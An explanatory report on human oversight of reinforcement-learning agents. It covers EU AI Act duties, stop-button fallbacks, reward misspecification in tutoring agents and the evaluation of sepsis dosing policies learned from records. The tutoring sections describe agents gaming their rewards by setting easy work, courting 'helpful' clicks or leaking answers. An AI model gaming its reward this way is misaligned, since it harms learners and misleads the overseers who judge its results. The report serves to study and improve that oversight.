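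A dosing agent will usually be high-risk under the AI Act because EU medical device law normally requires an outside assessment of software that recommends treatment. But the EU has told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission may then limit several of the Act's requirements for those products, including human oversight. Machinery law will set the requirements for robots that count as machinery. For aircraft, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

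Splitting an agent into parts doesn't avoid these rules. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission would treat a decision-making system and the agents that feed it as a single system. If one agent forecasts a patient's blood pressure and another uses the forecast to choose a dose, the provider has to consider both together.

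### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns providers, the organisations that develop a system. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures suited to its risks, autonomy and context. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires human approval of each action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

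For other systems, the provider must enable overseers to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The wording of these duties suits a system that gives one output at a time, and each duty is harder to interpret when outputs form a sequence.

An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do. For a dosing agent, that includes which patients and treatments its training records covered, and the coverage can shrink quickly as treatment goes on. Suppose doctors in the records chose a dose every four hours and matched the agent's preferred dose half the time. Of 10,000 patients, about 156 would have followed the agent's plan for a whole day, and only two or three for two days. A single accuracy figure would hide how little evidence there is for the second day.

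**Noticing anomalies.** Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect faults and unexpected performance. An unusual dose is harder to judge than a broken sensor because it may not be a fault. The provider would need to describe normal behaviour over a whole course of treatment, including the total amount of each drug and how far patients may drift from those in the records.

**Resisting automation bias.** Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. This is a modest duty, since being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. An agent that advises on 20 patients every four hours makes 120 recommendations a day. After hundreds of good recommendations, a doctor has reason to trust the next one and is less practiced at questioning it. Each accepted dose also affects the patient's condition, which the agent uses to make its next recommendation,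 so the doctor stops seeing how patients would have fared under a different plan.

The duty in Article 14 applies especially to systems that advise people, so a provider can't avoid it just by leaving the final decision to a doctor.

**Interpreting the output.** As in the two-step example, the value of a recommended dose depends on what follows it. To interpret the dose, a doctor would need to know what the agent would do next and when the benefit should appear. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available", so it is unclear how much effort a provider must put into better ones.

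An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produces. Some actions can't be reversed, such as giving a patient a litre of fluid. After an override, the agent still chooses the next action, in a situation that its own policy might never have produced. The provider should therefore specify whether the agent makes a new plan, returns to the old one or waits until someone tells it to resume. If a tutoring agent keeps selecting easy exercises, a teacher who can replace individual exercises but can't change the selection rule has little control over what the pupil practises during the year, unless the teacher stops using the agent.

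Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a stop button or similar procedure bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For an agent in the middle of a task, doing nothing may not be safe. If a traffic-signal agent freezes with one road on red, and 600 vehicles an hour arrive there, 100 vehicles will be waiting after ten minutes. Switching to a fixed timetable would be safer. Stopping a vasopressor suddenly can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, so a pump might keep infusing at the last rate and sound an alarm. But if that rate was the mistake, keeping it continues the harm. The right fallback depends on why someone pressed the button, and the provider has to design and test it as carefully as the policy it replaces. Article 14 doesn't address how an interruption affects an agent that is still learning.

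### What the organisation using it must do

Article 26 covers deployers, such as the hospital or school that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Competence and authority roughly match knowledge and causal power, two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. Article 26 barely addresses the overseer's incentives, although "support" might be read to include enough time. Deployers may organise their own staff, and the article does not limit how many patients or agents one person may oversee.

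A deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. For a dosing agent, this would mean checking that the hospital's measurements match those the agent learned from. If one hospital measures lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, every two hours and another measures it twice a day, the same policy may have to rely on much older readings in the second hospital.

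Deployers must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Suspending a program that reads one scan at a time is simple, but a hospital that suspends a dosing agent may have dozens of patients partway through the agent's treatment plans, so it needs doctors who know how to continue each treatment.

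The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months could be too short for a teaching agent. If a teacher notices in June that a pupil has had easy work since September, a school that kept only the minimum would have lost the first few months of evidence. Useful logs would record the version of the policy, what the agent observed, and any action a person substituted for the agent's choice. Even a complete log may not be enough to determine whether a treatment helped, as Zhang's proof shows.

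Under the EU AI Act, deployers must inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them, so a school would have to tell its pupils about a high-risk teaching agent. This duty does not cover a dosing agent that is high-risk only as a medical device, although medical law may require the hospital to tell the patient.

Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or requires a trial with the people who will oversee the system. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor, give them a working stop button and still have no evidence that they would stop the right doses. The articles leave out much of what Green wants governments to establish before they rely on oversight.

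### Standards that are still missing

Harmonised standards should give providers more specific instructions. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without such standards, providers and assessors have to decide for themselves what terms such as "effectively overseen" mean in practice.

The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final formal vote for any draft that does well in public consultation. They aimed to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. In July 2026, the European Union still cited delays to the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

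The Omnibus also sorts AI technologies into codes that show which ones each outside body is competent to assess. One code covers systems that "learn from their environment", and another covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. A dosing policy that is learned from old records and then frozen doesn't clearly fit either. It might fall under the code for systems that process structured data, but the assessors for that code may have no experience with the problems of learning a sequence of decisions.

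### Medicine, aviation and driving outside the Act

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The doctor's review thus replaces the regulator's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption, partly because urgency makes automation bias worse. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, but the independent-review condition still applies because it is in the statute. That condition would be hard to meet for a sepsis agent whose estimates come from a large neural network.

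Software that does count as a device may act without a person's approval if its maker can show that it is safe enough. For example, the FDA has authorised insulin systems that adjust doses automatically. It also lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes through a "predetermined change control plan", on which it issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan might allow yearly retraining on new records if the new policy passes fixed tests. It would be a poor fit for an agent that updates its policy after every patient, unless each update had to pass the tests before use.

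The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It included supervised and unsupervised learning but left reinforcement learning for later work. A company therefore could not use it to show that a control policy trained with reinforcement learning was safe, even if a pilot closely supervised the policy.

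Road regulators have been more willing to replace human attention with a technical safeguard. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver having to watch the road. The driver must remain available to take over when the car requests it. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop with a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally starts at least ten seconds after the request.

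Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Some vehicles will need a "user-in-charge" who can take over on request, while others will rely instead on a licensed operator to deal with problems. A user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, which reduces the risk, raised by Green, that a person will be blamed for a machine they couldn't control. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

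### The Singapore principles

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets out priorities for AI safety research after a conference in May. The consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and is not a policy document. A companion report proposes ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including interruptibility, legibility and human oversight, but companies have no legal duty to follow them.

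Article 14 of the EU AI Act includes both stopping a system and interpreting its output in human oversight. Separating the two makes it easier to see which one an agent lacks. For example, people may be able to switch a traffic agent safely to a fixed timetable without understanding its choices. A cyber defence agent may explain its plan clearly but carry it out too quickly for anyone to intervene.

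Other principles on the list reduce how much depends on an overseer. One is least privilege, the long-standing security practice of giving a program only the permissions it needs. If a defence agent has no permission to disconnect an intensive care unit's servers, an overseer doesn't have to stop it in time. This could be especially useful for cybersecurity agents that fall outside Article 14.

Bengio and colleagues caution that the evidence behind the principles varies considerably and that work on multi-agent systems is among the less mature areas. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which can make the oversight hard for people to verify. Article 14 doesn't forbid this, but it requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a high-risk system. A hospital that used a second AI to flag doubtful doses would still need a competent person in charge who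 knows how many bad doses the second AI misses.

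## Checking what a teaching agent is rewarded for

Reward misspecification occurs when the reward an agent maximises does not represent what people wanted. For example, if a school rewards a tutoring agent for correct answers, the agent may keep its pupils on questions they can already answer. It is then working exactly as specified. More training usually helps an agent that is bad at earning its reward, but when the reward is wrong, the agent may become worse for its pupils as it gets better at earning it.

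A teaching agent's goal is hard to oversee because harm can build up over a year of choices that each look harmless. People therefore need to check the reward before the agent starts teaching pupils, and afterwards compare the reward it earns with a measure of learning that it isn't trained on.

### What goes into a tutoring agent

A tutoring agent's state is a record of the student. Its actions are teaching moves, such as showing an example, setting a problem or giving a hint, and its reward usually depends on answers or test scores. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, describe an agent that helps children aged roughly 9 to 12 work out the volume of a box of chocolates. The state consists of eight numbers: the child's grade, score on an earlier test, maths anxiety, current step, failed attempts at that step,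 and three scores for the tone of the child's latest message. The agent replies with a direct hint, a guiding prompt, some encouragement or a smiley. When the child finishes, it receives this reward:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \max(0,\ \text{post}_i - \text{pre}_i) - 0.013\,h + 0.1\,u - 8q$$

Here pre is 1 if the child answered question i correctly before the lesson and 0 otherwise, and post is the same for after the lesson. The agent gave h hints, the child clicked a "helpful?" button u times, and q is 1 if the child quit early.

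A teacher can check this reward with simple arithmetic. Ten clicks on "helpful?" are worth as much as one more correct answer, so the agent benefits from being liked. It takes 77 hints to cancel one correct answer, so the penalty for hints is almost negligible. The formula also ignores losses. If a child gets two questions right that they missed before, but misses two they had gotten right, the agent earns 2 points even though the child's total score hasn't changed. These quirks may be harmless in a short lesson, but a teacher could ask about each of them without understanding the neural network that picks the replies.

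### Easy answers and later tests

Suppose an agent chooses ten problems a week for one pupil. The pupil gets nine right if the problems are easy and five right if they are harder, but a week of easy problems adds 0.1 marks to an end-of-year test out of 100, while a week of harder ones adds 0.6. An agent that earns a point per correct answer would choose the easy problems, and one that earns the test gain would choose the harder ones. Compared with the harder problems, the easy ones leave the pupil half a mark worse off each week, which no teacher would notice, and 18 marks worse off over a 36-week school year.

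Planning further ahead, which made action B worth choosing in the earlier two-step example, doesn't help here. Even if working on hard problems steadily raised the pupil's success rate on them from 50% to 90%, the agent would collect only about 252 correct answers over the year, compared with 324 from easy problems.

Students in real classrooms can also score better in practice while learning less. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) describes a trial with 1,000 Turkish high school students. Those who used GPT-4 did much better on practice problems but scored 17 percent worse once the AI was gone, probably because they had copied answers. No reinforcement learning agent chose their lessons, but an agent rewarded for those practice scores would have been rewarded when students copied.

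One repair is to pay more for harder problems. In *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), a wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns the problem's difficulty, a, minus that of the easiest problem available. For a pupil of ability x, the expected reward is:

$$\bar r(x,a) = (a - a_{\min}) \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-a)}}$$

The fraction is the pupil's chance of success. If a pupil has ability 0 and the easiest problem in the set has difficulty −2, problems of difficulty −2, 0 and 2 have success rates of 88%, 50% and 12%. Their expected rewards are 0, 1 and 0.48, so the agent picks the problem of difficulty 0.

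This is a better goal than counting right answers, but it depends on the minimum problem difficulty, which a teacher might change innocently. If the teacher adds easier problems and the minimum falls to −4, the difficulty that earns the highest reward for the same pupil drops to about −0.8, which the pupil solves 69% of the time. The lessons get easier even though the formula hasn't changed. The reward is also meant to keep pupils at the edge of their ability, and doesn't measure learning directly.

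Gaps in a simulated student can also distort the goal. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) trained an agent to teach, quiz or review with simulated learners who never forgot anything. The agent brought them to mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed sequence, but chose review least often, about 30% of the time, which is only slightly below an equal share. Still, review has little value for learners who can't forget, and training on them can't teach an agent that real pupils forget.

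### What trials with students have found

Researchers have tried to optimise teaching in this way since the early 1960s. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the underlying mathematics, proposed in 1960 that computers could tailor the order of instruction to each student, and his doctoral student Richard Smallwood tested an early policy on real students for his 1962 dissertation. By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 experiments comparing a learned policy with simpler ways of ordering lessons. The learned policy beat every alternative in 21 of them, made no significant difference in ten and did worse than an alternative in one. In the rest, the results were mixed or the policy helped only weaker students.

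Most of the clear successes involved simple material. Learned policies won 11 of 14 experiments on tasks such as vocabulary flashcards, where psychologists have good models of forgetting. The policies had no clear win where one topic depended on another, as in much of school mathematics. Two experiments rewarded agents for something other than learning. One agent succeeded in reducing the time students spent per problem, and the other in increasing the number of levels they completed in an educational game, but neither result shows that students learned more.

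In an inconclusive trial, Ruan and colleagues assigned 269 children to software with a story and the learning agent, and 70 to a plain version with neither. On the eight-question test, the first group improved by 0.84 questions on average and the second by 0.44, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A second study, with 35 children and a frozen policy, found no significant overall difference either. Children who started with two or fewer correct answers gained about two questions with the agent in both studies, but no advantage over the control group remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even a significant advantage might have come from the story instead of the learned policy.

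A trial in Taipei gives stronger evidence. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a five-month Python course at ten high schools. All students had the same lessons and chatbot. An agent picked the difficulty of each practice problem for a random half of the students, and the rest followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The agent estimated each student's mastery from signals such as serious attempts and the quality of their chatbot conversations. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem in the best one.

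Among the 770 students in the analysis, those who used the agent scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without digital devices. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling, though such conversions vary a lot between school systems. Beginners gained about 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

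The agent maximised performance in its own model of the student. The exam measured something outside that model, so it tested the agent's goal as well as the agent. Chung and colleagues also made every student complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. They did this to keep the two groups comparable, but it also kept the agent from leaving anyone on easy work all year. A teacher can understand and enforce a rule like that without knowing how the agent plans.

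### Tutors that give away the answer

Language models are prone to a related fault, giving away the answer, because their usual training rewards helpful answers. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor another model playing the student. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate on the problem after the dialogue, minus a penalty if judge models found that the tutor had leaked the answer or taught badly. With no penalty, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues, up from 29.3% before training. With a penalty of 1.5, it did so in 5.4%, but the student's improvement fell from 36 percentage points to 21.

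If the student succeeds 90% of the time after hearing the answer and 50% after a hint, the teaching agent earns more reward by giving the answer away whenever the expected penalty is below 0.4. If the judges catch only half of the leaks, the penalty λ has to be above 0.8 to make hinting the better choice. A penalty that works for one student and one set of judges may therefore fail with others.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test instead. After the dialogue, the simulated student tries a new variant of the problem and can see only its own side of the conversation, so it can't look up an answer the tutor stated. Without a further rule, the trained tutor still handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues. With a rule that replaced the reward with a fixed penalty for any handover or factual error, the figure was 31%. The student's gain was almost the same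 in both cases, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. Giving the answer away no longer raised the reward, but without the rule it didn't lower the reward either, so nothing in training discouraged it. The comparison used one training run per version of a small model, so the exact figures could shift.

The length of a training episode also affects what the agent is rewarded for. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help, and the benefit appears over many problems, but each of these episodes ended after one problem. In the largest trained model, requests for independent work disappeared. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves, although the reward didn't refer to them. An overseer who read a few dialogues would probably be impressed by the requests for justification and not notice that the tutor never asked the student to work independently.

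Even the leak rate depends on how it is measured. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that one untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave away the solution in 29.3% of dialogues, while Macina and colleagues got 93% for the same model. The later team used a different judge, allowed longer dialogues and also counted it as a leak when the tutor left only trivial work. A school comparing two products by their leak rates would need to know what each vendor counted.

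### Scoring good teaching

Designers can also reward good teaching directly. In *PEARL* (2026), a judge model scores the tutor on accuracy, withholding answers, managing the student's mental load, emotional support and several other criteria. An incomplete lesson earns no positive reward. These criteria cover more of what teachers value than a gain in test scores does.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, show how such a score can go wrong. They scored each plan of five learning activities by averaging how well the choices in each activity suited the learner. They then fine-tuned a model on examples that maximised this score. Across 30 cases, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1, while trained educators' ratings of the plans fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The educators didn't know which plans had changed.

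The problem came from how the score was calculated. Each activity was scored separately against a fixed description of the learner, so the highest-scoring plan repeated the best set of choices five times. The fine-tuned model did this in every case. It also used stock descriptions that no longer referred to the learner, which may explain part of the fall in ratings. The model was trained with supervised learning, but the same plan would be optimal for a reinforcement learning agent rewarded with this score.

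Judging the whole sequence could catch the repetition, but *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites benchmark results in which reward models and language-model judges became much less accurate as sequences grew longer. Tests of human learning are a better check, but they are scarce. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers often evaluate how language-model tutors teach, but much less often evaluate whether people learn from them. Evidence that learning lasts or transfers to new problems is especially limited.

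### What teachers and students can change

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. Human tutors approved, edited or rewrote every message drafted by LearnLM, a language model fine-tuned for teaching. They sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. After tutoring from supervised LearnLM, students got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor alone, though the results are also consistent with no difference.

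Pacing was the most common reason for an edit (44.3%). LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had understood the point or lost patience. Fixing each message gave the tutors no control over how much weight the model's training had put on asking questions.

In Ruan and colleagues' software, teachers and designers wrote the hints and prompts through a dashboard, while the researchers set the reward. Children could click "helpful?", which raised the agent's reward, or "I want to stop playing", which ended the activity and subtracted 8 points from the reward, as many as a perfect test gain added. The agent therefore had a strong incentive to keep a child in the activity, whether or not the child was still learning.

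Giving students more choice may not solve this. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Chung argues that students often don't know how much they understand or what to ask an AI tutor. This is a reason to let an agent choose problems, but it also makes students unlikely to notice when the agent has the wrong goal.

*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes an agent that controls when students may use generative AI. The agent's reward includes a large bonus when the student finishes the task, a small penalty for every time step, and three terms based on theories of learning. A teacher who wants pupils to struggle with a problem for a while might object to the time penalty, but only if they are told about it.

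### Reward reports

Reward reports are meant to put such choices in front of people. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the earlier policy proposal into a form with six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Besides the goal and the reasons behind the reward, designers have to list known failures and say how people can contest the agent's decisions. For the agent that chose ten problems a week, some of the entries might look like this:

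| Entry | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Higher scores on an unaided test at the end of the year |
| Performance metric, used as the reward | Gain on short weekly tests with new problems |
| Oversight metrics, kept out of the reward | Share of easy problems for each pupil; scores on a separate test each term |
| Known failure | An earlier version earned points for correct answers and set mostly easy problems |
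| Update trigger | A pupil gets more than 85% of problems right for four weeks running |
| Changelog | Date and reason for each change to the reward or the set of problems |

Separating performance metrics from oversight metrics is the most useful part. If the school added the separate test to the reward, the agent would optimise for it, and the test would no longer be an independent check. The update trigger also matters because, in the worked example, it would fire after four weeks, when the pupil had lost about two marks instead of 18.

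Gilbert and colleagues want designers to revise the report because an agent can change its surroundings in ways nobody predicted. For instance, teachers who see high scores in the software might spend less class time on a topic, and the agent's later records would then come from pupils who had been taught differently. The changelog would record what the school noticed and how the designers responded. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) extends the idea to systems that learn from use but aren't formally reinforcement learning, which would include many language-model tutors.

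The evidence for reward reports is still weak. Gilbert and colleagues filled them in for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, which shows that the form is usable, but they didn't test whether it prevents harm. A report also helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. One trigger they suggest is a demand for an audit from a group that can require one. In a school, that group could be the teachers of the subject, provided they can also suspend the agent while its designers revise the reward.

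## Approving a treatment policy learned from hospital records

Approving a dosing agent before use is a form of oversight. The people who decide, such as a safety committee, have more causal power at that moment than a bedside doctor will have later, because they can prevent any harm the agent might do by keeping it out of use. But they lack epistemic access. If the agent learned its policy from old records, nobody has ever treated a patient by following that policy, so they have to judge it from patients whom doctors treated in other ways.

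Besides checking that the policy meets medical-device rules, approvers need to know how the agent learned, how many patients the estimate of its benefit actually depends on, what the records leave out, and which dangerous doses it might recommend. Good answers can justify a careful trial, but they can't show that patients will do better.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known policy of this kind. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. The researchers developed it using 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, holding back a fifth for validation, and then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals.

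"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" (2018) divides up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and describes each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorts the steps into 750 groups with similar readings, and each group is a state. An action combines a dose of intravenous fluids with a dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Each treatment has five dose levels, from none to the top quarter of the doses that doctors gave, so there are 25 possible actions.

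The researchers then counted how often each action in a given state led to each possible next state. If 200 patients in one state received the same action and 30 of them were in a particular other state four hours later, that transition had a probability of 15% in the model. The researchers left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99. The program started from a random policy, calculated the value of every action in every state, switched each state to its best action, and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing.

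Because the grouping of patients depends partly on chance, the researchers built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value. This favours versions that scored well by luck, so the separate test hospitals were an important check. Under the chosen policy, patients there would have received vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice, and less fluid on average. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions.

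Approvers should ask how much the recommendations depend on how patient records were grouped. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) grouped similar sepsis records into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point. Four of the resulting policies agreed with the fifth on only 26% of treatment choices. The paper predates the AI Clinician paper and shares three authors with it, so it is a criticism of the general method.

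### Estimating results for a policy nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation commonly relies on importance sampling, the name for the reweighting of records explained earlier. For N patients, with R_n as the return for patient n and w_n as the weight of that patient's record, the basic estimate and its weighted version are:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

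The basic version is correct on average, but its estimates can vary widely. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, its estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100 by many orders of magnitude. The weighted version varies less but is somewhat biased.

A fixed policy gives one action in each state a probability of 1 and every other action 0. A patient's weight is a product over all the steps, so it is zero if the doctor chose a different action at any step. If doctors match the policy at 80% of steps, independently of one another, then about 1.2% of patients (0.8²⁰) receive treatment that matches it at all 20 steps. In a database of 10,000 patients, that leaves about 115, each representing about 87 of the original patients.

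If 80% of those 115 patients survived, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so a treatment that saved or killed five more patients in every hundred could easily go unnoticed. At 90% agreement, 1,216 patients would remain, but a policy that close to current practice has less room to improve on it.

Of the 3,855 patients whose real records made up Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

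Komorowski and colleagues avoided discarding histories by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. This helps less than it seems to. In the 80% example, if doctors always chose the same alternative when they departed from the policy, one departure would cut a history's weight by a factor of about 600. The roughly 576 patients with exactly one departure would together count about as much as one patient whose treatment matched the policy throughout. Approvers should therefore ask to see the distribution of the weights, as Gottesman and colleagues also recommend, as well as the size of the database.

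A quick calculation can also show whether an estimate is believable. If a share m of patients die and the outcome comes after T steps, the value is roughly γᵀ(100 − 200m). With 14 steps and a discount of 0.99, the doctors' value of 56.9 implies a mortality of about 17%, close to the actual 16.4% in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 implies less than 2%. Even with no discounting, it implies about 8%, half the actual rate. Changing two drugs is very unlikely to reduce sepsis deaths that much, so the estimate more likely reflects a problem with the evaluation than a benefit to patients.

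### What the records leave out

More records would not fix hidden confounding, which occurs when something missing from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of 10,000 patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and treatment makes no difference to anyone. If 10% of the mild group and 40% of the severe group die, overall mortality is 25% under every policy. Now suppose doctors' choices match a new policy at 95% of steps for mild patients but at 70% for severe ones. Over 20 steps, about 1,792 mild patients and only four severe patients match throughout.

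If the state includes severity, the weights correct the imbalance by counting each of the four as about 1,250 people. The resulting estimate is unbiased but depends heavily on those four. If doctors judged severity from something the database lacks, such as the look of a patient's skin, the weights can't correct the imbalance. The estimated mortality under the new policy is then 10%, so the policy appears to have prevented more than half of all deaths even though it has no benefit.

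Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the AI Clinician's 500 versions, a policy of never giving either drug scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that a no-drug policy is evaluated only on patients who needed no drugs, who are healthier. They argued that this doesn't affect the AI Clinician, which gives more vasopressors than doctors do. Their explanation of the no-drug result is sound, but it means the method can rank an absurd policy above real doctors. The AI Clinician's own score could still have a similar bias, even though it doesn't recommend that policy.

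Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The record may then show a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the agent could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. They also wanted the agent to be rewarded for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse but defended their reward, because some treatments that improve short-term measures like blood pressure have made long-term survival worse. An approver can't resolve that dispute from the records alone, but should know which side the designers took.

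Their critics' most striking example was weaker evidence. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the model using data from 5,366 patients and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the agent recommended no treatment. As noted in the reply, this was a different model trained on a different group of patients, and a single case proves little.

The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI Clinician's preferred action more than 5% of the time. That leaves 237 states, nearly a third, in which they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Approvers could view this figure less favourably than the reply presents it, because the agent had little evidence about those actions and doctors may have had good reasons for avoiding them.

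Komorowski and colleagues also found that patients died least often when their doses were close to those the AI Clinician recommended. Gottesman and colleagues showed that this is poor evidence for the policy. They plotted deaths against the difference between the given and recommended doses for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Both produced a similar U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths near the recommended dose. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will look good by this measure. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said it needed prospective testing.

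### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A later paper, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addressed a narrower question. It studied patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, who were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the study's agent, OVISS, decided only whether to start a second drug, vasopressin.

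The agent learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The researchers evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

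The adjusted odds of dying in hospital were lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the agent's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that were a causal effect over the whole stay, it would reduce mortality in a group from 40% to about 35%. Agreement was also associated with much less need for kidney replacement therapy, but not with less mechanical ventilation.

The study's strengths include its size, its outside hospitals and two checks for spurious associations, neither of which found one. It still doesn't establish a benefit, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to follow the agent. The data lacked the source of infection and how soon doctors brought it under control. A team that treats the infection quickly may also start vasopressin early, and its patients may survive because of the quick treatment of the infection.

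Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be, using a number called the E-value. For a harmful risk ratio RR, or the inverse of a protective one, it is:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9. The inverse is 1.11, which gives an E of 1.46. A hidden factor that raised the chances of both agreement and survival by about half could therefore explain the whole result. At the weaker end of the confidence interval, E is 1.27, so a factor of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt control of an infection could plausibly matter that much.

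The result also depended on choices with no obvious right answer. With a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1, which means no effect. The association was not significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by intensive-care doctors, the original reward gave the agent one point for each hour of survival and deducted 20 for a death, with further points for improvements in blood pressure and other measures. Without those further points, the agent earned as much for a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours as for one who died there after 44. Few patients or relatives would consider those outcomes equally good, and an approver could spot the problem without knowing machine learning.

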